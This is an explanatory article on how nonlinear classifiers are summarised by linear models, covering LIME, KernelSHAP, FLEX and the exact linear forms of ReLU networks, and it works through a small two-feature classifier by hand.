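# Transforming nonlinear multivariate classifiers into interpretable linear models: what the transformation preserves and loses

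## What does it mean to turn a nonlinear classifier into a linear model?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as a loan application to "will repay" or "will default", or a chemical compound to "causes mutations" or "does not". Many classifiers are nonlinear, meaning that their output depends on products, curves and switches, often too many for a person to understand the formula by reading it. A linear model is a weighted sum, which a person can read term by term. Researchers have therefore developed methods that describe a nonlinear classifier by a linear model, hoping to keep the classifier's accuracy while making it readable. A *linear summary* is any linear form that someone offers as such a description, however they obtained it.

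Most methods for turning a nonlinear classifier into a linear model keep the classifier to make the decisions and add a linear summary of it, so "transform" slightly overstates what they do. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) distinguish transparency, where people can inspect the model itself, from explainability, where an algorithm produces an account of the model's predictions, typically afterwards. Linear summaries mostly belong under explainability, and Vidal and Ferry warn that such accounts can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

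### Scores, thresholds and boundaries

A classifier works on features, the numbers that describe a case. A *multivariate* classifier uses many features jointly. The term is common in brain imaging, where the older practice relates each measurement channel to the experimental condition separately. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that combining channels can cancel the noise they share and so make weaker signals detectable.

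The classifier computes a single number, the *score*, from the features. It outputs one class label if the score is above a threshold and the other if it is below. In *Decoding Multiple Sound Categories in the Human Temporal Cortex*, a study that classifies brain scans, the score is a weighted sum of the measurements plus a constant, and its sign determines the label, so the threshold is zero. The inputs whose score equals the threshold form the *decision boundary*. For a linear classifier, this boundary is a straight line with two features, a plane with three, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent, with more. A nonlinear classifier's boundary can bend or consist of separate pieces.

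There is some choice in which number to use as the score. Many classifiers output a probability, which has to lie between 0 and 1, whereas a weighted sum can take any value. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the alternative of using the logit, the logarithm of the odds, which can also take any value. The weights then refer to changes in the logit, which are harder to connect with the final decision. For example, adding 1 to the logit moves a probability of 50% to about 73%, but a probability of 95% only to about 98%.

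### Reading a linear model

A linear model of p features has the form

g(x) = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wp·xp

where b is a constant and each w is a *weight*. If feature x1 rises by one unit, the score changes by w1, and it does so whatever the values of the other features. This independence is what allows a person to read the model one feature at a time. In a nonlinear classifier the effect of x1 may depend on x2, and then "the effect of x1" has no single value.

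Even in a linear model, the size of a weight is a poor guide to how much a feature matters, because it depends on the feature's units. Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, gives a formula that predicts a car's horsepower as 2.466 times its top speed in miles per hour, minus 13.13 times its length in meters, plus 0.063 times its engine displacement in cubic centimeters, minus 206.9. Length has by far the largest weight, but an extra meter lowers the prediction by only about 13 horsepower, while an extra 50 miles per hour of top speed raises it by about 123. If length were measured in centimeters, its weight would be a hundred times smaller, but every prediction would stay the same.

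A feature's *contribution* is the share of one particular score credited to that feature. Often it is the feature's weight times its value. Rousseeuw instead multiplies the weight by the feature's value minus its average. In a model of fuel consumption fitted to 297 cars, the average car weighs 1,562 kilograms, so a car of that weight gets a contribution of zero from its weight, and a car of 2,000 kilograms gets about 0.005 gallons per mile. The average is the *baseline* here, the reference input against which contributions are measured. A different baseline would give different contributions from the same model weights.

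A linear model can also be hard to understand. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that nobody can comprehend a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if they can inspect every weight. Correlated features can also make a model hard to interpret. In a model of loan applications, Rousseeuw replaced two features, the duration of the loan and the number of clients responsible for it, with their sum and their difference. The predictions did not change, but the two new features were almost perfectly correlated. They made large, opposing contributions that partly cancelled, and each contribution varied more than the total prediction did.

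### A classifier with two features

A classifier small enough to work out by hand shows the difficulty. It has two features, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and its score is f = x1 + 2·x1·x2.

| x1 | x2 | Score f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

The input to explain is (1,1), with a score of 3, and the baseline is (0,0), with a score of 0. The term 2·x1·x2 is an *interaction*, a part of the score that depends on the features jointly rather than as a sum of separate effects. Changing x2 from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the score when x1 is 1 and adds nothing when x1 is 0.

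Suppose that a linear form b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 reproduced all four scores. Then b must be 0 to match the score at (0,0), w1 must be 1 to match (1,0), and w2 must be 0 to match (0,1). With those values the form gives 1 at (1,1), where the classifier gives 3, so no linear form reproduces all four scores. In any linear form, the scores at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as the scores at (1,0) and (0,1), but in the table the two sums are 3 and 1. Spreading this difference of 2 evenly over the four inputs, so that the form misses each score by half a point, minimizes the largest error.

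If the summary only has to match the classifier at the baseline and at (1,1), many summaries qualify. The constant must be 0 and the two weights must add up to 3, so the weights could be 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0. The requirement that a summary give exactly the classifier's score at the input being explained is called *anchoring*. It fixes the total but not how the total is divided between the features.

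Labels are easier to match than scores, so a linear model can agree with a classifier on every label and still get some of the scores wrong. With a threshold of 2, the example classifier labels only (1,1) positive, and the linear score x1 + x2 with a threshold of 1.5 produces the same four labels.

### Three routes to a linear form

One approach treats the classifier as a black box. A researcher feeds it many inputs, records the scores, and looks for the weights that reproduce those scores most closely. The resulting simpler model, fitted to the classifier's predictions, is called a *surrogate*. Its *fidelity* is how closely its outputs match the classifier's on a stated set of inputs. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a surrogate to altered copies of a single input, and SHAP is another widely used method of this family. The approach works on any type of model because the researcher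 only needs to query the classifier, but the surrogate is only an approximation. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) object that a simpler model isn't guaranteed to be able to imitate a deep network, so a gap always remains between the surrogate and the network's actual mechanism.

Chu and colleagues derive the linear form algebraically from the network's internal structure. Many neural networks consist of weighted sums and simple switches, such as the unit that passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. Each input determines the setting of every switch, and with those settings held fixed, the network up to its final score reduces to one weighted sum. Chu and colleagues proved that such a network is equivalent to a set of linear classifiers, each valid in its own region of the input space. Language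 models contain smoother nonlinearities. For these, Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, used *freezing*, which treats an input-dependent quantity inside the network as a constant at its value for one input, so that the rest becomes linear. For the words "The bridge out of Marin is the", the linear system reproduced the output vectors of several models with a relative error of around one in a million. That system fails even for nearby inputs, so each new sentence needs a new computation.

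Another option is to change the features. If the product x1·x2 becomes a new feature, x3, the score in the table is x1 + 2·x3, which is linear and correct on all four inputs. *Supervised Classification* (2017), an overview of the field, describes building nonlinear classifiers the same way, by adding products or other transformations to the list of features and then training a linear classifier on the longer list. Here the formula shows which product to add. Nobody has such a formula for a language model, so researchers train another network to find suitable features. A *transcoder* is a sparse network trained to imitate one component of a language model, the MLP layer (a block of artificial neurons), using features that people can hopefully interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a *replacement model*, a copy of a language model with transcoders in place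 of the MLP layers, and computed the linear effect of each feature on later ones for a given prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the approach to a model that also takes images. Readers can interpret a weight in this kind of summary only if they can tell what the learned feature stands for.

### From brain maps to local explanations

Much of the early demand for such summaries came from brain imaging. A functional magnetic resonance scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and a classifier uses the activity in all of them to predict what the person was seeing or doing. Researchers can draw a linear classifier's weights as a picture of the brain. *Fast Bootstrapping and Permutation Testing for Assessing Reproducibility and Interpretability* notes that this picture is often called a "brain map" and used to draw conclusions about how the brain works.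 *What Makes a Pattern?* (Kragel, Carter and Huettel, 2012) showed that nonlinear classifiers can extract information about interactions within a brain region, but they don't provide such a map. *Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models in Neuroimaging* (Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues, 2012), a study using about 75,000 voxels, cites the lack of an established way to draw one as a reason nonlinear methods had not caught on.

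A single map for the whole dataset is a *global* summary of the classifier, while a *local* summary describes the classifier around one input. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) argued for local summaries in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, using what they called explanation vectors. The vector at a given input is the gradient of the class probability, which lists how fast the probability rises or falls as each feature increases slightly. A positive entry means that increasing the feature would raise the probability, and a larger one means a stronger effect.

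Their main application was drug discovery. They trained a classifier to predict whether a compound causes mutations from the counts of 142 molecular substructures, then computed an explanation vector for each of 4,512 test compounds. One substructure, the epoxide, generally pushed the prediction towards "causes mutations". But almost all steroids containing an epoxide had gradients just below zero for that feature, which matched what chemists already knew about steroids. A global ranking of substructures would have hidden this exception. The two-feature classifier has a similar problem. Switching on x2 adds 2 to the score when x1 is present and nothing when x1 is absent, so the average effect of 1 is wrong in both cases.

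Averaging a nonlinear classifier's gradients across scans can cancel effects as well as blur them. Rasmussen and colleagues showed six volunteers a flickering checkerboard on the left half of a screen, the right half, both halves or neither, then labelled the scans so that "both" and "neither" formed one class and "left" and "right" the other. No linear classifier can separate these classes using one activity level for each side of the visual cortex. More activity on one side favors one class when the other side is quiet and the opposite class when the other side is active, so the signs tend to cancel in an average. Signed average maps from classifiers trained on different halves of the volunteers correlated at only 0.36. Squaring the gradients before averaging raised the correlation to between 0.76 and 0.78 but lost the direction of every effect. As a compromise, the researchers sorted the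 scans into groups with similar gradients and drew a signed map for each group, which summarized the classifier with several linear pieces instead of one. These maps gave correlations between 0.53 and 0.61.

### Three readings of a weight

People tend to read the weights of a linear summary in one of three ways, often without saying which. In the summary of the two-feature classifier at (1,1), for example, x1 has a weight of 1 and x2 has a weight of 2.

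The formula for f contains no information about how often x2 and the class occur together, so the weight of 2 cannot show whether x2 is related to the class in the world. Some people still read weights this way, as when a neuroscientist concludes from a large weight that a brain region takes part in a task. Haufe and colleagues call this a widespread misconception and imagine a surgeon who relies on classifier weights to decide where to cut.

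A different reading concerns the classifier's behavior, meaning what the score would be if the input were different. Rousseeuw describes a young man whose loan application has a predicted success probability of 48%. The prediction rises to 89% if he gives a used car as the purpose, shortens the loan and has his mother apply in his place. That model is linear in the logit, so its weights are enough to calculate the result of any such change. The weights of 1 and 2 are less reliable. Removing x2 from (1,1) lowers the score by 2, but removing x1 lowers it by 3, not 1, and removing x2 from (0,1) makes no difference.

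The most ambitious interpretation is that the weights are the classifier's reasoning. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate their method with a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and they suggest that a doctor can accept or reject the prediction after understanding "the reasoning behind it". Ameisen and colleagues are more cautious about their own summaries, warning that a linear account can match a model's outputs exactly on a prompt and still use different mechanisms. This happens even with two features. The summary reaches 3 by adding 1 for x1 and 2 for x2, whereas the classifier multiplies the two features before it adds anything.

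## How is a linear model fitted to a classifier's predictions?

The usual way to fit a surrogate is least squares, which finds the constant and weights that minimize the sum of squared differences between the surrogate's outputs and the classifier's scores.

For the two-feature classifier f = x1 + 2·x1·x2, with all four inputs counting equally, the best fit is

g(x) = −0.5 + 2·x1 + 1·x2

Each weight here is the average score of the two inputs where the variable is 1 minus the average score of the two where it is 0. For x1 these averages are 2 and 0, so its weight is 2. For x2 they are 1.5 and 0.5, so its weight is 1. The surrogate is off by 0.5 on every score, so its squared errors add up to 1. The squared distances of the four scores from their average add up to 6. R², the share of the variation that the fit reproduces, is therefore 1 − 1/6 = 5/6.

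Although the surrogate's R² is 5/6, it gives 2.5 instead of 3 at (1,1). Someone who only wants to explain (1,1) might prefer a fit that is more accurate there and less accurate elsewhere.

### LIME

LIME gives more weight to inputs that resemble the one whose prediction it is explaining. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a nonlinear classifier sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". LIME explains the classifier's prediction for a single post in five steps.

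1. Describe the post by simplified features, one for each word in it. A feature is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing. For an image, each feature stands for a patch of similar pixels, which is either intact or grayed out. The classifier itself may use entirely different features.
2. Make altered copies of the post by deleting words at random. The number of words to keep is also random.
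3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score, here the probability of one class.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original post. The *bandwidth* σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance.
5. Choose a small number of words, K, with the lasso (a regression method that sets many weights to exactly zero), then fit their weights by least squares, multiplying each copy's squared error by its proximity weight.

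The newsgroup classifier was right on 94% of the test posts, but the words with large weights in LIME's explanation included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism".

Step 1 limits what LIME can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No patch is responsible for the label, so patch weights cannot explain it. They also warn that a classifier may be too nonlinear, even close to the input, for any linear explanation to be faithful. A user can check for this by measuring the surrogate's fidelity on the altered copies.

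The bandwidth affects the fitted weights even in the two-feature example. Suppose switching off a feature halves a copy's weight, so that (1,1) has weight 1, (1,0) and (0,1) have weight 1/2, and (0,0) has weight 1/4. The fitted weights for x1 and x2 are then about 2.33 and 1.33, instead of 2 and 1, and the surrogate gives 2.78 at (1,1). As the bandwidth shrinks further, the fitted weights approach 3 and 2, the amounts the score falls when x1 or x2 alone is removed from (1,1). The same classifier and input can therefore produce any of these explanations, depending on the bandwidth the user chooses. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that this choice is especially difficult with many features.

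### How a bandwidth can hide a feature

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived what LIME returns when the function it explains is already linear. They studied the version for numerical tables, which divides each feature's range into bins, by default four that each hold a quarter of the training data. LIME then replaces each feature of a perturbed copy with 1 if its value falls in the same bin as the original value, and 0 otherwise.

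With enough samples, LIME's coefficient for a feature is provably close to the feature's true weight (the function's gradient) multiplied by a constant. Features that don't affect the function therefore get coefficients near zero. But the constant is different for each feature. For the function 10·x1 − 10·x2, in a dataset with eight other features that had no effect, LIME with a bandwidth of 1 gave x1 a coefficient of about 11.4 and x2 about −4.1, although the two matter equally. With a bandwidth of 0.53, the coefficient of x2 fell to zero, while x1 kept a nonzero one.

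The bins cause this. For a linear function, the coefficient of x2 equals the average score of the copies inside the bin minus the average score of those outside it, with each copy weighted by proximity. If the copies' average value of x2 is in the middle of the bin, the copies above and below the bin cancel out, and the difference is zero. Narrowing the bandwidth moves that average away from the training data's average and towards the original input's value. The average can pass the middle of the bin on the way, which reverses the coefficient's sign. The sign in LIME's output for tables therefore shows whether being in the bin goes with a higher score than being outside it, which needn't match the direction the score moves when the feature increases.

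The surrogate also usually gives the wrong score for the input it explains, because it outputs the weighted average score of all the copies that share every bin with that input. Drawing more samples doesn't remove this error. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against taking the sizes of the coefficients too seriously. Their proof covers only linear functions, but the formula still held roughly in a test on a nonlinear model of house prices.

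### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP also fits a weighted linear regression to altered copies of an input, but it uses different weights and anchors the surrogate. Lundberg and Lee derived it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) from three requirements. First, the surrogate must be anchored. Second, a feature missing from the input must get a contribution of zero. Third, if the classifier changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, that feature's contribution must not fall. They showed that only the Shapley values meet all three requirements.

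Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. For a classifier, the features are switched on one at a time, starting from the baseline. A feature's Shapley value is how much the score rises when that feature is switched on, averaged over all possible orders. In the two-feature example, switching on x1 first adds 1, and x2 then adds 2. In the other order, x2 adds 0 and x1 then adds 3. The averages are 2 for x1 and 1 for x2, which sum to the score of 3.

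With 30 features there are more than a billion combinations to evaluate, so exact computation soon becomes impractical. KernelSHAP instead estimates the values by regression on a sample of combinations. It weights a combination with s of the M features switched on by

π(s) = (M − 1) / (C(M,s) · s · (M − s))

where C(M,s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. With ten features, a combination with one or nine features switched on has 70 times the weight of a combination with five. LIME, by contrast, gives little weight to copies with only one feature left, because they are far from the original.

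The weight formula divides by zero when no features or all features are switched on, so these two combinations get infinite weight. The surrogate must therefore match the classifier exactly at the baseline and at the input being explained. Software can enforce these two constraints algebraically. Alternatively, *shapr* (2025), a paper describing a software package, suggests replacing the infinite weights with a large number such as a million.

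Comparing two features, i and j, shows why this regression returns Shapley values. For each set of the other features, the relevant difference is the score when i joins the set minus the score when j joins it. Under the two constraints, least squares makes the gap between the contributions of i and j equal to a weighted average of these differences. The weights π(s) give every size of set the same total influence, divided equally among the sets of that size. Averaging over all orders weights the differences in the same way, so the Shapley values have the same gaps. Both sets of contributions also have the same total, so they must be identical. With only two features, the only set of other features is the empty one, so the gap is f(1,0) − f(0,1) = 1. The total is 3, so the contributions are again 2 and 1.

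The equal-weight regression also gave weights of 2 and 1, but the two methods generally disagree when there are more features. For example, if a classifier's score is 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise, equal-weight least squares gives each feature a weight of 1/4 and predicts only 0.5 when all three are present. KernelSHAP gives each a contribution of 1/3 and predicts 1. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) also found that LIME's proximity weights and the Shapley weights divide nonlinear effects differently among the features.

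Shapley values also depend on how missing features are filled in. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that KernelSHAP is correct only relative to that choice. In the example so far, a missing feature takes the value 0. If it instead takes the values 0 and 1 equally often, and the score is averaged over both, the baseline score rises to 1 and the contributions at (1,1) become 1.25 and 0.75 instead of 2 and 1. If features are correlated, one must also choose whether to draw the missing values independently, which can create unrealistic inputs, or from cases that match the features still present.

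Lundberg and Lee showed that, for a linear classifier with independent features, the Shapley values are the contributions Rousseeuw uses, measured from each feature's average. KernelSHAP therefore treats x1 and x2 evenly in 10·x1 − 10·x2, but tabular LIME does not.

### Repeated runs and nearby inputs

LIME generates its copies randomly, so each run on the same input fits a slightly different surrogate. According to *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024), coefficients can change in size and even in sign from run to run. Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the randomness to cause little trouble because distant copies have small weights.

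The size of the problem varies a lot between settings. *ITL-LIME* (2025) measured how much the selected features overlapped across repeated runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a deep neural network on one dataset, standard LIME scored 0.79 and a variant, S-LIME, scored 0.97. Results on images were fairly consistent in *Inpainting Insights* (2026), which ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images. Agreement between runs on how to rank the ten most important patches averaged 0.889, where 1 is perfect.

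KernelSHAP's regression also uses random samples when there are too many combinations to try them all. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) compared LIME with SHAP by running each 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four datasets. They counted how many of the top-ranked features had contributions that stayed clearly separate from one another across runs. With a random forest as the classifier, SHAP's ranking was more stable than LIME's for every input in two datasets, for 84% of inputs in another and for 64% in the last. In the first two datasets, SHAP gave nearly the same contributions in every run.

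Using more copies reduces this kind of instability. In Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis, the random error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so using four times as many halves it. But more copies don't help if two almost identical inputs really have different explanations.

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) tested how much explanations differ between similar inputs. They searched within a distance of 0.1 of an input for the point where the explanation changed most relative to the change in the input. In a two-dimensional example, LIME's and SHAP's explanations were stable when the classifier was linear but varied considerably between neighboring inputs when it was a small neural network. On images of handwritten digits, a little random noise barely changed the predicted probability but sometimes changed LIME's explanation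 greatly.

Some of this variation may be legitimate, since a nonlinear classifier can depend on different features at two nearby points even if it scores them the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that someone debugging a model may want to see such changes. Explanations that are more local may also be less stable. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proved a limit on how fast the explanations of a continuous version of LIME can change between inputs. The limit is the classifier's steepest gradient divided by twice the spread of the samples, so halving the spread doubles the limit.

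Stable explanations aren't necessarily more accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and a third method on two simple types of classifier whose true feature contributions can be calculated. LIME came closest to the true contributions on two measures of similarity but was the least robust of the three.

### Short explanations that match the score

LIME can limit an explanation to a few features, but it doesn't guarantee that the linear model matches the classifier's score at the input. KernelSHAP guarantees this match, called anchoring, but usually gives every feature a contribution. If the smaller contributions were dropped to shorten the explanation, the rest would no longer add up to the score. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) requires both anchoring and at most k nonzero weights.

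In one example, a bank's model sets a customer's interest rate at 8%. In an explanation with two features, her low debt lowers the rate by 3 percentage points and her short credit history raises it by 11. These contributions add up to the 8% rate.

Many short explanations match the classifier's score at the input being explained, so Koriche and colleagues choose between them by *relevance error*. This is the average squared difference between that score and the classifier's scores at all inputs where the explanation's weighted sum is the same. Suppose an explanation of (1,1) in the two-feature example may use only one feature and no constant. The candidates are 3·x1 and 3·x2. 3·x1 has the same value at (1,0) and (1,1), where the classifier's scores are 1 and 3. 3·x2 has the same value at (0,1) and (1,1), where the scores are 0 and 3. If all inputs are equally likely, the relevance error is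 2 for 3·x1 and 4.5 for 3·x2, so 3·x1 is the better explanation.

Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is extremely hard in general. An algorithm has to search through the possible sets of features, and evaluating even one candidate can require counting over exponentially many inputs. Koriche and colleagues proved that for neural networks the problem is NP^PP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that combines this kind of search and counting. They therefore minimize the *fidelity error* instead, which is the average squared difference between the outputs of the surrogate and the classifier over random inputs near the one being explained. This error is easy to estimate from samples.

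Low fidelity error guarantees low relevance error, because they proved that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^k × fidelity error

Here a larger σ means a tighter neighborhood, the opposite of LIME's bandwidth. Each feature of a random input keeps its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^−σ). Among inputs with the same weighted sum as the original, an anchored surrogate always outputs the original score, so its fidelity error on them is exactly the relevance error. These inputs have a total probability of at least 1/(1 + e^−σ)^k, the chance that all k features in the explanation keep their values. The other inputs can only add to the fidelity error. With five features, the factor (1 + e^−σ)^k is 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3. A low relevance error doesn't guarantee a low fidelity error, so minimizing fidelity error may miss an explanation that is highly relevant but fits poorly elsewhere.

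Koriche and colleagues compared their two algorithms with LIME and MAPLE, which uses a random forest to decide which samples count as close. They explained ten predictions on each of 16 datasets, with a limit of five features per explanation. LIME did not match the model's output in any of the 160 cases. In 7 of the 80 cases from the eight datasets with classifiers, where the labels were coded as −1 and +1, it was off by more than 1. MAPLE failed to match the model's output in 84% of all cases and often used far more than five features, averaging nearly 600 in one dataset.

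LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than the exact algorithm, for example 0.094 against 0.104 on COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset. But its advantage was strongly correlated (0.92) with the gap between its linear model's output and the classifier's output at the input being explained. LIME's relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other, and was typically 1.3 times as high. In tests on four datasets, LIME had a higher relevance error with 100,000 samples than the new algorithms had with 100 samples.

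The test of relevance favors the new algorithms, since Koriche and colleagues designed them to keep relevance error low and LIME has a different objective. The failures to match the output are harder to dismiss, because a user would expect an explanation of a prediction to at least add up to that prediction. Still, for the classifiers, the algorithms only had to match a label of −1 or +1, not the underlying score, which would show how close the case was.

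### One surrogate for the whole dataset

In *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, White (2026) fits a global surrogate to classifiers that can give each input several labels, such as the topics of an email. The method, FLEX, is based on Fisher's linear discriminant, which separates two groups with a weighted sum.

For each label, FLEX averages the features of the inputs the classifier gave that label and subtracts the average of all other inputs. It then multiplies the difference by the inverse of a matrix that describes how the features vary and correlate within the groups. A feature gets a large weight if its two averages are far apart compared with its usual spread, after allowing for correlated features. FLEX pools the data from all labels to estimate this matrix, because a rare label has too few examples for a reliable estimate of its own.

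White applied FLEX to six classifiers on each of five datasets. The measures of fidelity included AUC, the chance that the surrogate gives a higher score to a label the classifier assigned than to one the classifier didn't assign, and precision, the share of the labels assigned by the surrogate that the classifier also assigned.

| Dataset | AUC across the six classifiers | Precision across the six classifiers |
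|---|---|---|
| Yeast (genes) | 0.901–0.979 | 0.683–0.876 |
| Emotions (music) | 0.947–0.970 | 0.697–0.758 |
| Scene (images) | 0.969–0.988 | 0.553–0.648 |
| Genbase (proteins) | 0.956–0.986 | 0.245–0.579 |
| Enron (emails) | 0.994–0.995 | 0.853–0.896 |

AUC is high everywhere, but precision is often poor. AUC measures only the ranking, and when labels are rare, a surrogate can rank well and still assign many labels wrongly. If a classifier assigns a label to 10 of 1,000 inputs and the surrogate assigns it to those 10 and 30 others, precision is 25%, even though the surrogate may rank the remaining 960 correctly. In the worst case on Genbase, the classifier had not assigned about three of every four labels the surrogate assigned.

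Nonlinearity can't be the only cause of the low precision. One of the six classifiers, logistic regression, is already linear, and FLEX still reached a precision of only 0.579 on Genbase and 0.648 on Scene for it. White attributes the low precision on Genbase to the pooled matrix, which is nearly impossible to invert reliably for that dataset. For a random forest on Genbase, precision was 0.334 with the pooled matrix and 0.967 with a separate matrix for each label. On Enron, though, pooling raised AUC from 0.814 to 0.994.

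All of these figures come from the inputs White used to fit the surrogate, so they don't show how well it would predict the classifier's output on new inputs. The concern is greatest for Enron, where each label has 1,001 weights but an average of only 64 positive examples. White also compared FLEX with decision trees and lasso regressions, but scored those on new inputs, which gave FLEX an advantage.

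FLEX uses only the features and the predicted labels, so two classifiers that assign the same labels get the same weights, even if they work differently internally. White found that pairs of the six classifiers disagreed on average on 0.4% to 10.7% of predictions, depending on the dataset. Yet for one Enron label, the logistic regression and a nearest-neighbor classifier had none of their 20 most important features in common.

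## When can a neural network be rewritten exactly as a linear model?

LIME, KernelSHAP and FLEX use only a classifier's inputs and outputs. With access to a neural network's weights as well, it is often possible to calculate a linear form that gives exactly the network's score. Depending on the network, this form is valid for a whole region of inputs or only at the input used to calculate it.

### Networks made of linear pieces

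A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds up the results, and adds a constant, its *bias*. It then applies an activation function to the sum, commonly ReLU (rectified linear unit). A ReLU neuron outputs the sum if it is positive (the neuron is "on") and zero otherwise (the neuron is "off").

Two such neurons can reproduce the four scores of the two-feature classifier. Neuron A receives x1, neuron B receives x1 + x2 − 1, and the score is

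f = ReLU(x1) + 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Of the four inputs, only (1,1) switches B on, which adds 2 to the score, just as the product 2·x1·x2 did.

OpenBox, the method of Chu and colleagues, starts by running the input through the network and recording which neurons are on. At (1,1), A and B both receive 1, so both are on. OpenBox then replaces every neuron that is on with its sum and every neuron that is off with zero. The score becomes x1 + 2·(x1 + x2 − 1), which simplifies to −2 + 3·x1 + 2·x2. At (1,1) this gives 3, as it should. It also gives the right score at any other input that switches both neurons on, such as 2.3 at (0.9, 0.8). The network has four linear forms in total:

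| A | B | Where it applies | Linear form |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 > 0 and x1 + x2 > 1 | −2 + 3·x1 + 2·x2 |
| on | off | x1 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | x1 |
| off | on | x1 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 > 1 | −2 + 2·x1 + 2·x2 |
| off | off | x1 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 0 |

In a deeper network, OpenBox repeats the substitution layer by layer. As long as the earlier neurons keep their settings, a later neuron's input sum is still a linear function of the features, so a linear inequality like the ones in the table determines whether that neuron is on or off. A region is the set of inputs that satisfy all of these inequalities. It is therefore a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Chu and colleagues proved this for every activation function made of straight pieces, not only ReLU.

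The linear form matches the network throughout a region, not just at one point, so its weights are the only ones that fit there. But the weights don't show why the input is in that region, so OpenBox also reports the coefficients of the inequalities that define it. For (1,1), a full account of the score would include both the form −2 + 3·x1 + 2·x2 and the conditions x1 > 0 and x1 + x2 > 1.

### Biases

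The −2 in the linear form comes from B's bias. At (1,1), the weights times the feature values add up to 5, but the score is 3. Measuring the contributions from the baseline (0,0) doesn't remove this mismatch, because (0,0) is in a different region. The score falls by 3 between (1,1) and (0,0), while the weights imply a fall of 5.

This problem disappears if the network has no biases. Arcadia Science (2025) describes the general rule for ReLU networks of this kind: multiplying the input by the network's *Jacobian*, the matrix of its derivatives at that input, reproduces the output exactly. For example, the following network has no biases but gives the same four scores as before:

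f = 3·ReLU(x1) − 2·ReLU(x1 − x2)

When x1 is positive, the score is x1 + 2·x2 if x1 is larger than x2, and 3·x1 if x1 is smaller. Neither formula has a constant term, so the contributions of x1 and x2 add up to the score. The input (1,1) is on the boundary between the two regions, and both formulas give it a score of 3.

The two networks give the same scores on all four inputs but have different exact weights at (1,1). The weights depend on what each network does between those inputs, which the four scores don't measure.

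### How many linear forms are there?

A network with N ReLU neurons has at most 2^N on/off patterns, so each extra neuron can double the number of linear forms. Far fewer patterns may occur in practice. Chu and colleagues trained a network with two input features and 22 hidden neurons and found only 266 patterns, although the limit is about 4.2 million. They attribute this to each neuron's state depending strongly on the neurons in earlier layers. Having only two features also limits the number. Each neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line, and the four lines of this network's first layer can divide a plane into at most 11 regions, fewer than the 16 on/off patterns of four neurons.

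OpenBox collects the linear models that apply to the training data and adds a new one when none of them applies to a new input. But 266 linear models are too many for a person to read as a description of one network. OpenBox is more practical for explaining the network's output for a single input or a group of inputs in the same region.

### Exact weights in practice

Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on small networks that distinguish photographs of ankle boots from bags, or coats from pullovers. On 600 test images for each task, OpenBox matched the network's probabilities exactly, as the algebra guarantees. For coats and pullovers, the outputs of LIME's surrogates were far from those probabilities, and some were outside the range from 0 to 1. Setting the pixels with the largest OpenBox weights to zero also changed the network's predictions more than doing the same with LIME's weights. For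 about half the images, OpenBox gave identical weights to the image and its nearest neighbor, because both were in the same region.

The exact weights were not always readable, and for coats and pullovers they formed a cluttered picture. The researchers then trained another network whose weights had to be non-negative and mostly zero. Its linear forms clearly highlighted collars and shoulders, and its test accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 86.8% for the first network. Changing the network, rather than the method of explaining it, made the weights easier to read.

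In this second network, a single region contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, and its linear form classified 89.4% of them correctly. Chu and colleagues compare this to a "divide and conquer" strategy, in which the network sets aside a few difficult images so that one linear classifier can separate the rest. But that linear classifier would still be right on at least 88% of the training images if it classified all 8,000, while an ordinary logistic regression reached 84.7%. A better linear model could therefore have provided most of the network's advantage over logistic regression on the training images.

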